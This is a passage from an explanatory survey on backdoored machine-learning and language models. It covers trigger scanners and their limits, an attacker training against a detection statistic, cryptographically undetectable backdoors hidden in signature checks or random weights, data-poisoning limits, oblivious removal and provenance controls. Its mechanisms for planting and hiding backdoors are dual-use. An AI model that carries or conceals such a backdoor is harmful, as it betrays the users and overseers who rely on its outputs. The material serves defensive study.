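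The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, so it is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on a site with many thousands of models. The last step also used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code. A defender looking for a different behaviour would need to design a suitable test, although the search for candidates does not require knowing the behaviour in advance. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence and notes that it may miss some types of backdoor and cannot examine models available only through an online service.

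Triggers defined by meaning are particularly hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, with one setting for choosing tokens, not the complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activations when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

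An attacker who knows the detection method can train against it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a statistic that revealed part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the model. When the attacker added this statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on both backdoors tested. The attack still succeeded every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change.

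### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that attackers can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe.

The attacker is a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank. It delivers the model but keeps a secret key that lets it flip the model's decision on any application by slightly altering the application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the delivered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The scope of this guarantee depends on what the bank can see.

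| | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | answers to its queries | all weights and the training data |
| Models covered | any classifier | networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | lattice problems are hard (cosine networks), or sparse PCA is hard (ReLU networks) |
| What the attacker changes | adds a signature check to the model | only the random numbers used in training |

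**Black-box access.** A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, so do digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature. A procedure added alongside the classifier checks the signature and flips the decision if it is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Even examples of altered applications would not help the bank create new ones.

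Someone who reads the model's code can see the construction's checking procedure and tell that something is wrong, although they still cannot produce a working trigger. The black-box theorem therefore does not show that backdoors in downloaded models are undetectable.

**White-box access.** Here the attacker has to hide the backdoor in the weights. The theorem applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the hidden layer's weights are random and training sets only the output layer. The classifier's answer is the sign of

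Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

where each g_i is a list of random weights, b_i is a random shift and w_i is a trained weight. The attacker draws the g_i so that adding a secret vector to any input x shifts every cosine by about half a turn. A cosine at 0.1 turns, for example, moves to 0.6 turns, and its value changes from 0.81 to −0.81. All the terms change sign, so the answer does too.

To notice this, the bank would have to distinguish the attacker's g_i from ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an efficient way of doing so would also solve lattice problems, which underlie much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. If those problems are as hard as assumed, spectral signatures and similar methods must fail here. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only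 a few of many variables, is hard.

The white-box theorem does not cover most modern networks, because their developers train all the layers. Nobody had shown that this kind of backdoor would survive such training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can get the key by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor can survive further training, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent does not change it.

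Neither theorem covers an attacker who only poisons data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor rule that enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot be hard to learn, because the victim's training has learned it. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat that training and reconstruct the rule. Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this. Both sides easily learned a rule based on one secret position in the text, and neither could learn a cryptographically hard rule. But the defender needs examples labelled by whether they activate the backdoor, and getting them is often the main difficulty. The proof also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised with a secret key.

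### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain that a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first looking for germs.

Suppose the correct score is 0.75·x1 + x2 − 3, and an attacker has made a model return −10 at (2, 2). The defender can recover the correct score without querying (2, 2) by picking two random points with (2, 2) halfway between them, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3). The model returns 0.25 and 0.75, and their average, 0.5, is the correct score at (2, 2). If the attacker has corrupted a few other points, the defender can repeat this with many pairs and take the median of the averages.

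The attacker cannot prevent this by corrupting most of the points, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. This protection requires the queried points to look like typical inputs. Randomised smoothing, a defence that averages the model's answers at points close to the input, lacks this protection, because an attacker who knows how far from the input those points can lie can corrupt every point within that distance while barely reducing overall accuracy.

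The method only needs queries and assumes nothing about the model except accuracy, which the defender can test. It does make strong assumptions about the task:

- If the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can clean the answer to one input at a time. This is called local mitigation.
- If they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, the defender can produce an entire clean model, which is global mitigation. This class covers yes-or-no functions that depend on only a few inputs, as well as shallow decision trees.

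The method guarantees that the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, though they can still be wrong where the clean model would be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no such method works for every possible distribution of data, so any method must assume something about the task. Whether a picture shows a stop sign is not close to a linear function of its pixels. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work for practical models.

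### Controlling where data and models come from

Developers who control their own training can prevent some backdoors. They can record where each dataset came from, check files against published hashes, and restrict who may change labels. They can also limit the influence of remaining poison by training separate models on different parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Reese and colleagues recommend combining such records with filters and monitoring after deployment, because no single safeguard is sufficient. They also warn that insiders can use legitimate access to alter data or weights.

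A customer who pays someone else to train a model could demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Such a proof would not rule out the white-box backdoor, because the attacker there follows the program faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers. The customer would also have to supply those numbers, or have several independent servers generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The customer must also specify the training program, which is difficult for someone who hired the provider for its expertise.

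None of this helps much with a finished model downloaded from a public website. A matching hash shows that the file is the one its publisher released, but an honest publisher may have trained on poisoned data or started from another backdoored model. The new owner can scan the model, prune it and filter its inputs, but Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. For critical uses, the safer choice is a model whose developer can document its training, or a system that limits the damage a wrong answer can do.
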